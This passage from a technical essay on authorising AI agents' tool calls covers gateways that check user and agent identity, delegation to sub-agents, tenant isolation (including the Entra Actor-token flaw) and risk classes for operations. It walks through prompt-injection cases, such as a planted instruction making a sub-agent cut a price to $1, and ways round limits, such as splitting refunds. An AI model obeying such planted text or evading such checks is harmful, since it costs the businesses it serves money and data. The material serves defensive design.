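4. The gateway queries an internal authorisation service. If the tool is restricted, both the engineer and Casper must have access to it.
5. The gateway forwards the call. Snap's own tool servers pass the token on to the internal service that does the work. For an outside product, the call goes through Snap's Auth Translation Service, which adds the engineer's credentials for that product.

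A tool call succeeds only if both Casper and the engineer have access to the tool. If the tool belongs to one team and the engineer is not on that team, the call fails even if Casper may use the tool. It also fails if the engineer has access but Casper has no grant for the tool.

An agent at Snap gains rights of its own through grants. Each agent has a machine account and starts with read-only defaults. Before an agent can use a destructive tool, its own team and the tool's owner must both approve. Agents act as themselves unless Snap has allowed them to act for people, as it has for Casper and a few others.

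The Auth Translation Service existed before the gateway, and the security team owns it. Snap's engineers considered storing users' OAuth tokens in the gateway, but they would have had to build a second system to renew the tokens. Users now log in to an outside product once, and the service refreshes their credentials where the product allows it. This also keeps the credentials out of the gateway and the tool servers.

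The gateway covers more than 60 MCP servers and over 1,100 tools. In the week ending 11 October 2026, people and Casper made about 1.6 million calls through it. This volume is good evidence that a large company can check two identities without making agents too slow or awkward to use, but it doesn't measure how many wrong calls the check stops.

Snap relies on Casper and a few other services to identify the requester before those services ask for a token, so a compromised Casper could be a serious problem. Kodathala's gateway verifies the user's own signature, so it depends less on the agent's software, but every client has to do more. Snap's method is probably easier to adopt for a company whose staff already work in Slack. A company that adopts it should guard the program that verifies Slack's signature as carefully as it guards the gateway.

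### A shared chat channel

Suppose Ana and Carla are both in a channel with the support agent. Ana asks what a refund on order 4417 would involve, and Carla writes, "Go ahead." The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) observes that traditional identity systems assume long-lived human accounts, whereas one agent may act for many users at once. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, has a section on agents with several users.

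The simplest rule is to treat the person whose message triggered a call as its only requester. Carla wrote "go ahead", so the gateway checks Carla and refuses the call because order 4417 belongs to North. In aiAuthZ, Carla's message would not enter Ana's session. Either outcome is safe, but Ana has to confirm the refund herself.

The case is harder if Ana writes the last message after Carla has posted something misleading. If the agent's software puts the whole channel into the model's context, Carla's text can influence a call that the gateway correctly attributes to Ana. The company could allow an operation only if everyone in the channel has the right to it. This would change little in a channel of North's clerks, but Ana and Carla have no rights in common, so the agent could do nothing for either of them while both were present. Giving the model only the requester's messages is less drastic,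 but it defeats part of the purpose of a shared channel.

Where the agent sends its reply is a separate decision from whether the call is allowed. If the agent looks up one of North's articles for Ana, the gateway can check the actor and correctly allow the call, but if the agent then posts the result in the channel, Carla can read it too.

### A sub-agent

Ana and the pricing agent may both change North's prices, but the support agent may not. When Ana asks the support agent about lamps, it reads a planted instruction to cut a lamp's price to $1 and passes the job to the pricing agent. The pricing service receives the nested token shown earlier and, as RFC 8693 requires, considers only Ana and the pricing agent. Both may change prices, so the service allows the cut, which the support agent could not have made directly.

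Allowing only what all three parties are permitted to do would stop this. Surapani and colleagues similarly hold that, in a well-formed system, authority only narrows as it passes from person to agent to sub-agent. They add that delegation can branch and merge, so it may not follow a single line. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys tokens that enforce the narrowing cryptographically, so that no later agent can widen the authority it received.

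Under strict narrowing, however, the pricing agent can change a price at the support agent's request only if the support agent also has that right. Giving the support agent that right would let a planted instruction change prices without involving a second agent. Specialist agents are useful partly because the general agent lacks their rights. A company that wants this division could permit the exact chain of three, using access lists like those of Lampson and colleagues, and have the pricing agent accept only a few kinds of request from the support agent.

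RFC 8693 allows either policy, provided the authorisation server applies it. When the pricing agent asks for its token, the server knows which token it is exchanging and can refuse, or issue one with a narrower scope. The pricing service then needs only the top-level claims. Uber has built something similar. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes thousands of Uber services that agents can reach through MCP. According to InfoQ (2026), Uber's agents exchange their token at every hop, each new token is valid only for its intended recipient, and the token that reaches the gateway contains the whole chain of participants.

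Snap's token identifies only the original requester and the calling agent. It would omit any agent in the middle of a longer chain, so Snap would have to trace that agent through its logs.

### A person who leaves in the middle of a task

Ana has asked the agent to work through a list of refunds, one every five minutes. At 11:50 the agent receives a token that lasts an hour. Ana's employment ends at noon, and the next refund is due at 12:05.

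If the gateway checks only the token's signature and expiry, the agent can issue nine more refunds on Ana's authority after she has left the company, the last at 12:45. Disabling her login may not stop them. Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging one token for another does not tightly link the two, and that cancelling the first need not cancel the second unless the company builds that in. Lampson and colleagues made delegations expire after about 30 minutes unless the program renewed them, and each renewal had to go back up the chain to its source. Under that scheme, a delegation made at 11:50 would allow three refunds after noon, whereas a gateway that looked up Ana's status before each call would allow none.

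The lookup seems the right choice for refunds, since it takes only one query and a mistake loses money. Short lifetimes are a reasonable fallback for services that cannot reach the staff directory. Kodathala's active message has a similar effect, because Ana cannot sign a new one after she leaves the company and her last one soon lapses. But it also lapses when she goes to lunch, so long tasks stop even for staff who are still authorised to continue them.

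Stopping Ana's own agent may not be enough. Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent's plan has changed, and that a stored result can remain available after the right to see its source has ended. They describe a scheme, VERA, that withdraws individual links in the delegation graph and lets a shared agent continue if it still has another valid path. If North's manager had separately asked for the same refunds, the work could continue under the manager's authority. Otherwise somebody at North has to take over the list, and from the next refund onwards the actor is the agent acting for that person.

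### A scheduled job

At 2 a.m. there is no message from Ana to verify. Lampson and colleagues recognised this problem with batch jobs in 1992. They suggested an always available program that would renew a user's delegations after the user logged out, but said they had not worked out the details.

OAuth has since supplied refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without the user. Jones and colleagues allow an authorisation server to issue one for work that continues when the user is absent, and Microsoft supports the same approach for agents that run long background tasks. The job then acts for Ana every night, but it stops when she leaves and may gain unintended rights if she becomes a manager.

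The alternative is to let the job act as itself. The intersection rule then applies to only one set of rights, so the company has to keep that set small, as it does for North's nightly job.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) takes a stricter position, holding that agents "must function only with a user delegation". This makes somebody answerable for everything an agent does, but it is hard to reconcile with the database in Stevens's design, where the agent reads the same tables whoever is asking. Many calls also have no person behind them. Automated jobs at Snap make several million calls a week under service accounts, more than people and Casper make together. Attaching an employee's name to each of those jobs would give the gateway a person to check, but that person would not have requested the call. A named owner who answers for the job and reviews its rights would provide most of the accountability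 without giving the job the owner's authority.

If Ana tells the agent to refund every late order under $20 each night, the job belongs to her, not the company. It should run on her behalf until a set end date, and each run should stay within the rights she and the agent have that night.

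## The tenant: whose data the call may touch

A gateway can identify both Ana and her agent correctly and still refund the wrong shop's order. Suppose Ana types 4471 when she means 4417. Her token is genuine, clerks may issue refunds, and the agent works at both shops. But order 4471 belongs to South, while Ana's rights cover only North's orders, and the order number doesn't show which shop an order belongs to.

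The two shops are tenants of one shared system, and Ana belongs to only one of them. *Tenant isolation*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that a user can be "authenticated and authorized, and still access the resources of another tenant". Here "authorized" means authorised by role, which establishes that Ana may issue refunds but not for which shop. AWS's *The isolation mindset* adds that developers will sometimes cross a tenant boundary by accident, so a shared mechanism outside their code should control access. A gateway can be part of that mechanism.

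### The agreement condition

Write *t* for the tenant of a thing. A call may go ahead only if

*t*(session) = *t*(object), and, where the call needs an approval, *t*(approval) = *t*(session).

The session is the verified login or job behind the call, and the object is whatever the call would read or change.

| Call | Session | Order | Approval | Tenant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana refunds $40 on 4417 | North | North | Not needed | Pass |
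| Ana refunds $40 on 4471 | North | South | Not needed | Refuse |
| Ana refunds $140 on 4417 | North | North | South's manager | Refuse |
| Ana refunds $140 on 4471 | North | South | South's manager | Refuse |

In the last row, the order and the approval match. South's manager may have approved that refund for Carla, so a gateway that compared only the order and the approval would let Ana use Carla's approval.

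If a call names several orders, each one has to match. A missing tenant must count as a failure, which the code has to handle carefully because many programming languages treat two empty values as equal. A help article that both shops use must be explicitly marked as shared, and neither shop may edit it through the agent. Ana should get the same error for South's order as for an order that does not exist, since otherwise she could find out which order numbers South has used.

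### Where the gateway gets each tenant

| Source | What it can establish | Can the model influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer of a verified token, or a tenant claim in it | The session's tenant | No |
| Hostname, such as `north.example` | Which shop's service the request is addressed to | Yes, if it can choose between servers or write a web address |
| Argument, such as `shop: "north"` | Only what the model wrote | Yes |
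| Lookup of the order in the company's records | The order's tenant | It chooses the order, but not the recorded owner |
| Approval record | The approval's tenant | No, if the manager's own login sets it |

AWS's *Identity and access management* recommends making the tenant part of every user's identity. The gateway can then take the session's tenant from the token. The issuer's name may be enough to identify the tenant if each shop has its own authorisation server, but shops that share a server need a separate tenant claim in the token. The nightly job has no user, so its tenant comes from its registration.

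The tool call's argument is the worst of these sources. AWS's *Implementing tenant isolation using Agents for Amazon Bedrock in a multi-tenant environment* (2024) describes language models as unfit to handle tenant information securely, because an attacker can change that information through prompt injection. It recommends passing the information between ordinary software components and giving the model only data that already belongs to the tenant.

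The order lookup is reliable for only one side of the comparison. If a programmer also took the session's tenant from the order, the check would compare South with South for Ana's call for 4471 and let it pass, and it would pass every other call too.

### The Entra flaw

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, had a flaw of this kind until July 2025. An Entra tenant is one organisation's directory of users, groups and applications. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the discoverer's write-up, explains how an attacker could have taken control of almost any tenant. The software involved acted on behalf of users, though it was not an AI agent.

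The attack used one token inside another. When Microsoft's mail service, Exchange, needed to act for a user at another service, it obtained an Actor token, signed by Entra and valid for 24 hours. Exchange then placed this inside a second token that named the user and the tenant. The second token was unsigned, so anyone who held an Actor token could place it inside a new one containing any user's identifier.

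1. The researcher obtained an Actor token in a test tenant, here called A.
2. The researcher wrapped it in an outer token that named a different test tenant, B, and sent both to Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing directories.
3. The researcher expected a refusal because the tenants differed. The interface instead reported that the user did not exist in B.
4. The researcher put in the identifier of a user who did exist in B, and the interface returned B's data.

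The interface had accepted the signed Actor token as valid and looked up the named user in B, without checking that the tenant in that token matched the tenant in the unsigned outer token. A careless version of the agreement condition would also have missed the mismatch, because the outer token named B, the user existed in B, and the data belonged to B. A appeared only in the signed token. The session's tenant therefore has to come from something the caller cannot write.

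An attacker needed only a tenant's ID, which is public, and a user's identifier. Entra issued those identifiers in sequence, so guessing one would have taken minutes to hours. The attacker could then have found and impersonated a global administrator, created accounts, and accessed the organisation's email and files. The victim's logs did not record reads of the directory. Changes usually left an entry that combined the administrator's username with Exchange's display name.

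Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide three days after the report. In August it also stopped outside applications from obtaining Actor tokens for that interface. Microsoft found no abuse in its own telemetry, but customers had no log of reads to check this for themselves. The researcher tested each step only in tenants they controlled, so the claim about almost every tenant is a well-supported inference.

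### Context diversion

In *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, Okutomi (2026) calls this type of failure context diversion. It occurs when a service accepts cryptographically valid material for a different tenant, actor, task or other context than it intended. The Entra flaw fits the definition because the Actor token was genuine and the interface accepted it in the wrong tenant.

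Okutomi's remedy depends on keeping observed values, which come from the request or its credentials, separate from expected values, which come from the verifier's own policy. An observed value becomes an expected one only if that policy says so. At a refund server that belongs only to North, the expected tenant is North, so the server refuses even a valid token for South. A gateway for both shops cannot fix the expected tenant in advance, but it can verify that the caller is Ana, find her shop in the company's membership records, and use that shop as the expected tenant for the rest of the call.

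The draft also bars a verifier from matching display names, repairing aliases or relying on a model's interpretation in the final decision, unless the rules explicitly provide for it. A gateway should therefore not assume that "North Ltd" means `north`. Okutomi's draft is an individual proposal and leaves message formats to further specifications, so a company can adopt the distinction now but cannot implement the draft as a finished protocol.

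### An exposure without an attacker

Asana, which sells project-management software, had a cross-tenant failure in its MCP server in 2025. UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes Asana's notice that a bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other MCP users. Asana released the server on 1 May, apparently with the bug in it. It found the problem on 4 June, took the server offline, and notified customers on 16 June. In the meantime, its status page described the outage as maintenance, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

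The bug affected roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Users might have seen other organisations' projects, tasks and files, but only within their own access limits. That sounds like the case where a role still applies but the tenant boundary does not, though this is a guess because the public accounts give no technical cause. Asana said it had not been hacked, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's data. Asana still asked customers to review what they had retrieved and delete anything that was not theirs.

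### Putting the boundary in the credential

A gateway's tenant check does not cover requests that reach South's systems by another route, so it helps if the credential itself works at only one shop. AWS's *Introducing and applying tenant context* points out that tenant context is hard to share when different organisations run the services, because each authenticates callers differently. One solution is to exchange the token at the tenant's own authorisation server. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced in April that a managed version was generally available.

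According to AWS's *Supported authentication patterns*, the new token still names both user and agent but is meant for only one audience, or receiving service. AWS's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents* works through an example with a travel-booking agent and two client companies. With the two shops in their place, it would run like this:

1. Ana logs in, and the agent receives a token that is good only for calling the gateway.
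2. The agent calls North's refund tool. The gateway verifies the token and finds the authorisation server that the company has configured for that tool.
3. AWS's identity service sends Ana's token to North's authorisation server and requests a token for North's refund service.
4. North's server checks that it trusts the issuer of Ana's token and that AWS's service may make exchanges. It then signs a new token, in which the subject is still Ana but the audience is North's refund service.
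5. The refund service checks the issuer, audience and scopes before any of its business code runs.

If anyone presents this token at South, the audience does not match, and South's service returns HTTP status 401 without relying on the gateway. A thief could still use the token at North until it expired, so AWS recommends short lifetimes.

AWS lists three places where this design enforces the boundary, but all three check the audience, and none compares Ana's shop with the shop whose tool the agent called. Suppose a planted instruction makes Ana's agent call South's refund tool. The gateway would request a token from South's authorisation server, which trusts the same login server as North's. In the example, which uses Okta's identity software, the exchange authenticates AWS's service and does not limit scopes by the user's groups. South's server would therefore apparently issue Ana a genuine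 token for South, with every scope the gateway requested.

Two later checks limit the damage in AWS's example. The authorisation server adds a claim based on the user's groups, and the booking service refuses to create a booking unless that claim permits it. The service also files each booking under both the company and the user, so a stranger's search finds nothing. Filing orders by user would not suit the shops, where every clerk needs to see the shop's orders. The company should instead compare tenants before the exchange, or have South's server refuse anyone who is not on South's staff. Doing both would be better, because South's server would still refuse outsiders if the gateway made a mistake.

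The exchange also requires AWS's service to authenticate itself to each authorisation server with a secret credential. AWS warns that anyone who steals that credential could obtain tokens for any user at every tenant it covers. Using a separate credential for each tenant limits the damage to one tenant.

For companies that keep all their tenants' data behind one authorisation server, AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* describes an MCP server that obtains temporary database credentials limited to the session's tenant. If a programmer forgets to filter a query by shop, the database should still not return South's rows.

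### A consultant with accounts at both shops

Priya advises both shops and may issue refunds at either. Logging in identifies her but not the shop she is working for. NHIMG's *Multi tenant SaaS architecture depends on tenant aware auth* describes the missing steps as finding the user's memberships and then selecting one as active.

Priya should make that selection herself, with a control outside the conversation. If the gateway inferred the shop from each order instead, this would be more convenient and would never exceed her rights, but text hidden in one of North's articles could cause a refund at South. The agent could also read South's sales figures and put them into an article for North, and each call would pass its own tenant check. Allowing only one active shop per session prevents both problems, provided that switching shops also starts a new conversation. Otherwise, South's figures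 remain in the model's context when Priya switches to North.

Comparing the two shops' sales requires data from both. For that task, the company could provide a separate read-only operation that both shops have agreed to, without giving Priya a general exception to the condition.

Linked accounts can also expose a user's identifier to another tenant. When an Entra user accepted an invitation to another organisation, that organisation's directory stored the identifier of the user's home account. *One Token to rule them all* explains that an attacker there could have read the identifier and used the flaw to impersonate the user in their home tenant. The attacker could have moved from one tenant to the home tenants of all its guests, and then to the home tenants of those tenants' guests. An identifier for Priya's account at South may appear in North's records, but knowing it should never help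 anyone act at South.

### The operator's support staff

Tom works for the company that runs the agent and belongs to neither shop. He needs to see why a refund at North has failed. A tenant value that matches everything would be an easy way to give him access, but the agreement condition would then always pass in his sessions, and one planted article could affect every shop. sysdesign-wiki notes that administrators who work across tenants break isolation on purpose, so they need their own policies and audit.

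Tom can open a one-hour session for North alone, with a recorded reason. The session's tenant is then North, even though Tom works for the operator, and the usual comparison applies. Read access is usually enough to diagnose a failure. Tom should use his own account rather than Ana's, so that the logs show his name and North can tell his actions from hers.

### Cached tool lists and results

A gateway may save a server's tool list to avoid requesting it again. If it shows North's saved list to Carla's agent, the list may include a tool that only North should have. A gateway that checks each call will still refuse this one, so the direct harm is small. But if the shops can write their own tool descriptions, the mistake also gives South's model text written by North, which could act as a prompt injection. AWS's *Apply fine-grained access control with Bedrock AgentCore Gateway interceptors*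 describes filtering tools by user, agent and current permissions, so even a list saved for the right shop can go out of date.

Cached results are more dangerous. Suppose Ana looks up order 4417 and the gateway saves the answer under the tool's name and arguments. When Carla looks up the same order, the name and arguments match, so she receives a North customer's address without any check on her rights. The gateway should apply its policy before it reads the cache, and it should include the tenant in each cache key. If staff at the same shop are allowed to see different data, the key should also include the user or role. The agent's long-term memory needs the same separation.

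Even then, an answer can go to the wrong caller. Docker's *CVE-2026-25536* describes such a flaw in MCP's official TypeScript library, where one client could receive another's response if a developer used a single server object for several connections. Carla could receive Ana's answer even if both requests were legitimate and passed every check. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10 and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected. Sending one request at a time will not reveal this kind of bug, so the company needs to send overlapping requests from both shops, probably hundreds of times, and check that every answer contains only the caller's own data.

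## The capability: which operation is requested and how risky it is

Ana and order 4417 both belong to North, so the tenant check passes whether her agent looks up the order, refunds it or deletes it. The gateway still has to work out which operation the call would perform. The name that policy uses for each operation is called a capability.

### Tool, capability, scope and object capability

| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
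|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function the agent can call | `issue_refund` |
| Capability | A named operation that policy can permit | "Refund an order" |
| OAuth scope | A label in a token for a kind of access | `refunds:write` |
| Object capability | An unforgeable reference that carries authority with it | A reference that can refund order 4417 and do nothing else |

Some products tie scopes to tools. The software company Progress documents an MCP server whose configuration maps each tool name to a list of scopes. A client without the right scopes cannot see the tool, and gets an error if it calls the tool anyway. This mapping is easy to set up, but it allows or blocks the whole tool regardless of the arguments.

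Hardy wanted object capabilities for the Tymshare compiler. An object capability is a reference that grants permission to whoever holds it, whereas with a named capability the gateway looks up whether Ana has permission. Suppose Ana clicks on order 4417 and her order screen gives the agent a reference for refunding that order. A planted instruction to refund order 4420 would pass the actor and tenant checks, but it would fail because the agent has no reference for that refund. The drawback is that trusted software has to create the right references before the model needs them, which is awkward if Ana asks the agent to find the late orders itself and refund them.

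*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a credential that comes close to this. It is a signed token that specifies an agent, what the agent may do, the resource (such as one bank account), an expiry time, and whether the agent may delegate the right. On every request, the agent must also prove that it has the private key for the identity in the token, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it.

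### Why policy should name the operation

Suppose the company gives the agent a general database tool, `run_sql`. One call might read a help article, another might change a price, and a third might delete the table of orders. A rule that permits `run_sql` permits all of them. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a command-line tool, which can harmlessly list files or, after the agent has read planted text, collect secrets and send them away. The paper uses "capability risk" for what a tool can do in general and "activation risk" for the danger of a single call.

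The gateway could parse each SQL statement and classify it by capability, but this is easy to get wrong because a statement that looks like a read can call a stored function that changes data. If the gateway cannot determine which operation a call performs, it should treat the call as the most dangerous operation the tool allows. Giving the agent narrower tools or a read-only database login is usually better than parsing SQL.

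Several tools can also perform the same operation. *Authorization in MCP systems* (Andreasyan, 2026), a talk for the policy-engine company Cerbos, shows a catalogue with both `refund_issue` and `refund_bulk`. A $100 limit on `refund_issue` would not cover `refund_bulk`, but a limit on the capability covers both. It also covers any refund tool added later, provided somebody maps that tool to the capability.

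### From a call to a capability on a resource

Ordinary web services often put the resource in the address, so any gateway can identify customer 12345 from `/customers/12345`. Andreasyan points out that MCP puts the resource among the arguments instead. Each tool can use its own argument names, so the gateway needs a mapping of which argument holds the customer or the order.

COAZ ("Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN", pronounced "cozy") is a proposed standard for writing such mappings. AuthZEN is the OpenID Foundation's standard format for requests to a decision point, each of which has a subject, an action, a resource and a context. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced two drafts on 31 July. The COAZ Framework can apply to any protocol, and the COAZ-MCP Binding applies it to MCP. The paper's example is a tool called `get_customer`, which Alice uses through an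 agent while working on a support case.

| Part of the question | Where the value comes from | Value for Alice's call |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | `$token.sub` | `alice@example.com` |
| Action | `$tool.name` | `get_customer` |
| Resource, of type `customer` | `$params.customerId` | `cust-12345` |
| Context: agent | `$token.?client_id` | The agent application's identifier |
| Context: case | `$params.caseId` | `case-67890` |

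An earlier draft from February, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, sets out the procedure:

1. The tool's server publishes the mapping with the tool's description, so the gateway receives it when it asks for the tool list.
2. When a call arrives, the gateway verifies the token.
3. The gateway fills in the mapping from the call's arguments and the token's claims.
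4. It sends the resulting question to the decision point.
5. It forwards the call only if the answer is yes.

If the mapping refers to an argument that the call lacks, the gateway must return an error and must not run the tool.

One call can require more than one permission. In the February draft, the `copy_object` tool needs permission to read the source and permission to write to the destination. Its mapping produces a separate check for each, and the call goes ahead only if the decision point approves both.

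#### Default and declared mappings

The July binding has a fixed default mapping for every MCP method, so a gateway can authorise basic messages without configuring individual tools. A tool can override the default by declaring its own mapping. In the February draft, the default action is the tool's name.

For `issue_refund`, the company could declare the action as `refund` and the resource as the order identified by `order_id`, and put the amount in the context. It could declare the same action for `refund_bulk`. The mapping uses only the call and the token, so the gateway or the decision point still has to look up the order's tenant.

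A declared mapping comes from the tool's own server, which is a weakness if the company does not run that server. The server's operator could falsely declare that a tool which deletes orders only reads them. The February draft advises gateways to check that a mapping is well formed and refers to real arguments, but a false mapping can pass both checks. The company should therefore review each outside mapping and keep its own approved copy.

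#### The user in the subject, the agent in the context

COAZ puts Alice in the subject and her agent in the context. Tulshibagwale and Olivier explain in the February draft that this lets a policy judge the two independently. It also lets a company reuse its existing rules for Alice, since she is the subject whether or not she uses an agent.

Those older rules do not test the context, so the agent could get all of the user's rights. To apply the intersection rule, the company has to add conditions on the agent. In the July example, the question mark in `$token.?client_id` appears to make the agent's identifier optional, so a rule should also refuse the call if the identifier is missing. `client_id` identifies an OAuth client, which may not be specific enough if several agents share one. A company that uses delegation tokens could take the agent's identity from the `act` claim instead.

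### Permission to call the tool, or to touch the resource?

The working group disagreed in March about what the gateway should request from the decision point. In *Updated COAZ proposal*, a message to the group's mailing list, Auto De Medeiros (2026) used the example of a tool called `get_file`. The gateway could request a decision on whether a person may call `get_file` with a certain path as its argument, or on whether that person may read the file at that path.

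Auto De Medeiros, who works at Bloomberg, preferred to check permissions on the file rather than on the tool. Most MCP tools sit in front of systems that already have permissions, so a company can reuse those instead of writing new ones for tools. He accepted that both checks might matter in some cases. The company could first check whether it has given the person access to MCP at all, then rely on the file's permissions for the rest.

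Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Updated COAZ proposal*, replied that the draft already allowed for both, because a decision point can base its answer on the tool's name alone and use finer detail only where necessary. Two other members, Alex Babeanu and Martin Besozzi, wanted the group to settle the plain translation from MCP messages to AuthZEN questions first. Babeanu thought that publishing mappings in tool descriptions belonged in a separate profile for MCP. Besozzi warned that changing MCP's schema would require the MCP community's agreement and support in its software libraries. Tulshibagwale answered that COAZ did not change the schema in a way that needed such agreement. The July drafts, with their fixed defaults and optional declared mappings, look like a compromise between these positions.

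For the two shops, the question about the resource matters more because only it distinguishes Ana from Carla. The question about the tool is still useful for limits that apply only to agents. For example, if the company found a bug in `refund_bulk`, it could block that tool without taking away anyone's right to issue refunds.

### The Open Agent Passport

COAZ translates a call into a question but leaves the rules to the company. The Open Agent Passport (OAP), which one of Kodathala's simplified designs imitated, also specifies the form of the rules and the order in which to apply them. Uchibeke (2026), who founded the company that develops the reference version, presents OAP as an open specification in *Before the Tool Call*.

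A passport is a signed credential for one agent. It contains the agent's identifier and status, a list of capabilities such as `payments.charge`, and limits. The example in the paper allows up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day, and restricts which web domains the agent can contact. The passport also has an assurance level, which records how thoroughly someone has verified the party behind the agent. The levels range from self-attestation, through a confirmed email address, to government identification and financial records.

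The rules are in policy packs, one for each kind of operation. The pack for refunds requires every call to include an amount, a currency and a reason code. Each rule pairs a condition with a reason for refusal, such as an amount above the passport's limit. Uchibeke lists 21 packs, covering payments, files, code, messaging and other areas.

The system verifies the passport's signature on every call. The published algorithm then runs in this order:

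1. If the passport is not active, deny.
2. If the requested capability is not in the passport, deny.
3. Find the policy pack for that capability. If there is none, deny.
4. If the passport's assurance level is below the pack's minimum, deny.
5. Test each rule in the pack. If any condition for refusal is true, deny and give the reason.
6. If the passport requires approval, escalate to a person.
7. Otherwise, allow.

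Every outcome produces a signed log entry. The algorithm uses no language model, so the same inputs always give the same answer. It refuses a request if the policy is missing.

Because the limit is checked before approval, entering the company's $100 rule as the passport's transaction limit would make a $140 refund fail at step 5 and never reach a manager. The company would have to set a higher limit and require approval at step 6, but the published algorithm reads that requirement as a single yes or no from the passport, so a $40 refund would need approval too. Step 6 also exists only in the specification, and Uchibeke notes that companies currently have to build it in their own applications.

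The rules use only the current call and the passport. They don't keep a running total, so on their own they cannot enforce the $25,000 daily cap, and an agent could exceed it with many small payments. Uchibeke acknowledges this type of attack and has drafted rules for the next version that track totals. Because the passport describes the agent, Ana and Carla would get the same answers through a shared agent unless the company added their identities and shops to the call's context and wrote rules for them.

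### Who assigns the risk class

A risk class is a label that determines which checks a capability needs. *Tool Gateway, Approval, and Audit Trail* puts these labels in a policy file that the operator writes. Reading a help article is low risk and needs no approval. Creating a ticket is medium risk and needs a manager's approval. Writing to the production database is critical, and the file permits no agent role to do it. The chapter also makes `risk_class` a field in the request to the gateway. The gateway should fill in that field from the policy file, because if the model could write it, a planted instruction could make the model label a refund as low risk.

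A tool's description is not a safe source either. MCP tools can carry annotations, which label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to interact with outside systems. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March post that these are hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Annotations from a company's own servers are more useful because the company can check them against the code.

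*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) lists the coding agent Codex CLI among programs whose approval step uses these annotations. The paper counts a tool as destructive if it has an effect outside the conversation that is hard to undo, including deletion, payment and sending messages. `issue_refund` meets that definition because it makes a payment.

Many tools have no usable label. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers from the official registry and found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Each server labelled either all of its tools or none. A larger census, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), covered 98,291 tools and found the destructive label set to true or false on 65.8%. But most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the destructive label meaningless. Only 12.9% had a label that could distinguish a destructive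 change from a harmless one.

MCP's defaults treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. A gateway that followed them would require approval so often that staff might stop reading the requests. The company therefore has to classify its tools itself.

### How the amount and the recipient change the class

A $40 refund and a $4,000 refund are the same capability, but a mistake with the larger one costs a hundred times as much. A class can therefore depend on the arguments. Suppose `issue_refund` also accepted a destination account. The company's policy might be:

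| Capability | Circumstances | Class | Result after the actor and tenant checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an article | Any | Low | Allow |
| Refund an order | Up to $100, to the card that paid | Medium | Allow |
| Refund an order | Above $100, to the card that paid | High | Allow only with the manager's approval |
| Refund an order | To any other account | Critical | Refuse |
| Delete an account | Any | Critical | Refuse |

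The destination matters because a mistaken refund to the original card goes to a known customer, while a refund to a new account could go to anyone. Mellafe Zuvic's redirected payout was dangerous for the same reason.

The gateway can use the amount to choose the class, even though the model writes it, provided the tool pays exactly that amount. If the model writes $40 to avoid the approval rule, only $40 leaves North's account. A model's claim that a refund is "low risk" doesn't limit what the refund does. The gateway has to get the original card from the payment records.

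The February draft of COAZ shows how easily such a rule can go wrong. Its example marks a transfer as highly sensitive if the amount is above 10,000, whatever the currency, so a transfer of 10,001 yen, worth less than $100, would count as highly sensitive while one of 9,000 pounds would not. The example also treats any transfer in dollars as domestic, even if the account is abroad.

An agent could split a $140 refund into two of $70, so the company also needs a limit on total refunds. In Andreasyan's example, a support agent named Alice may refund up to $50 on her assigned ticket. The decision point also looks up the total refunded that day. If the total and the cap are in cents, like the refund amounts, they are $414 and $500, which leaves room for only one more $50 refund.

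The danger of a call can also depend on what happened earlier in the session. Model Context Protocol's March post cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Whether an email search is dangerous depends on the agent's other tools. The company could raise the class of any outgoing message after the agent has read both private data and a page that strangers can edit.

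### Fixed classes or computed scores

The alternative to a fixed class is a score that adds up several signs of risk. Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol uses

*score* = min(100, *B* + *F*<sub>resource</sub> + *F*<sub>context</sub> + *F*<sub>history</sub> + *F*<sub>anomaly</sub>),

where *B* is a starting value for the capability. At the standard setting, the protocol approves a call with a score up to 39, sends it to a person from 40 to 69, and denies it from 70. Fernandez's example values give these results for an agent with a clean record:

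| Call | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, public resource | 35 + 0 = 35 | Approve |
| Payment, public resource, outside working hours | 35 + 0 + 15 = 50 | Ask a person |
| Payment, sensitive resource | 35 + 15 = 50 | Ask a person |
| Payment, restricted resource | 35 + 45 = 80 | Deny |
| Read, restricted resource | 0 + 45 = 45 | Ask a person |

A score helps when several weak signs together justify a check that none would justify alone. A late hour, an unfamiliar network and a recent refusal are each common, but less common together. A score can also account for repetition. Fernandez sent 500 payment requests that each scored 35 in isolation. The system approved all 500 when it used the same scoring without memory of earlier requests. The full protocol approved two, then began to escalate requests and later deny them.

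Repeated calls are hard to count correctly, though. In an earlier version of the protocol, an agent's frequent harmless calls in one area could raise its score in another and cause false refusals. The current version counts repeated calls separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource. If each order is its own resource, a planted instruction to refund 500 different orders once each would not raise that count. The company could catch this with a daily limit on refunds, which doesn't require a score.

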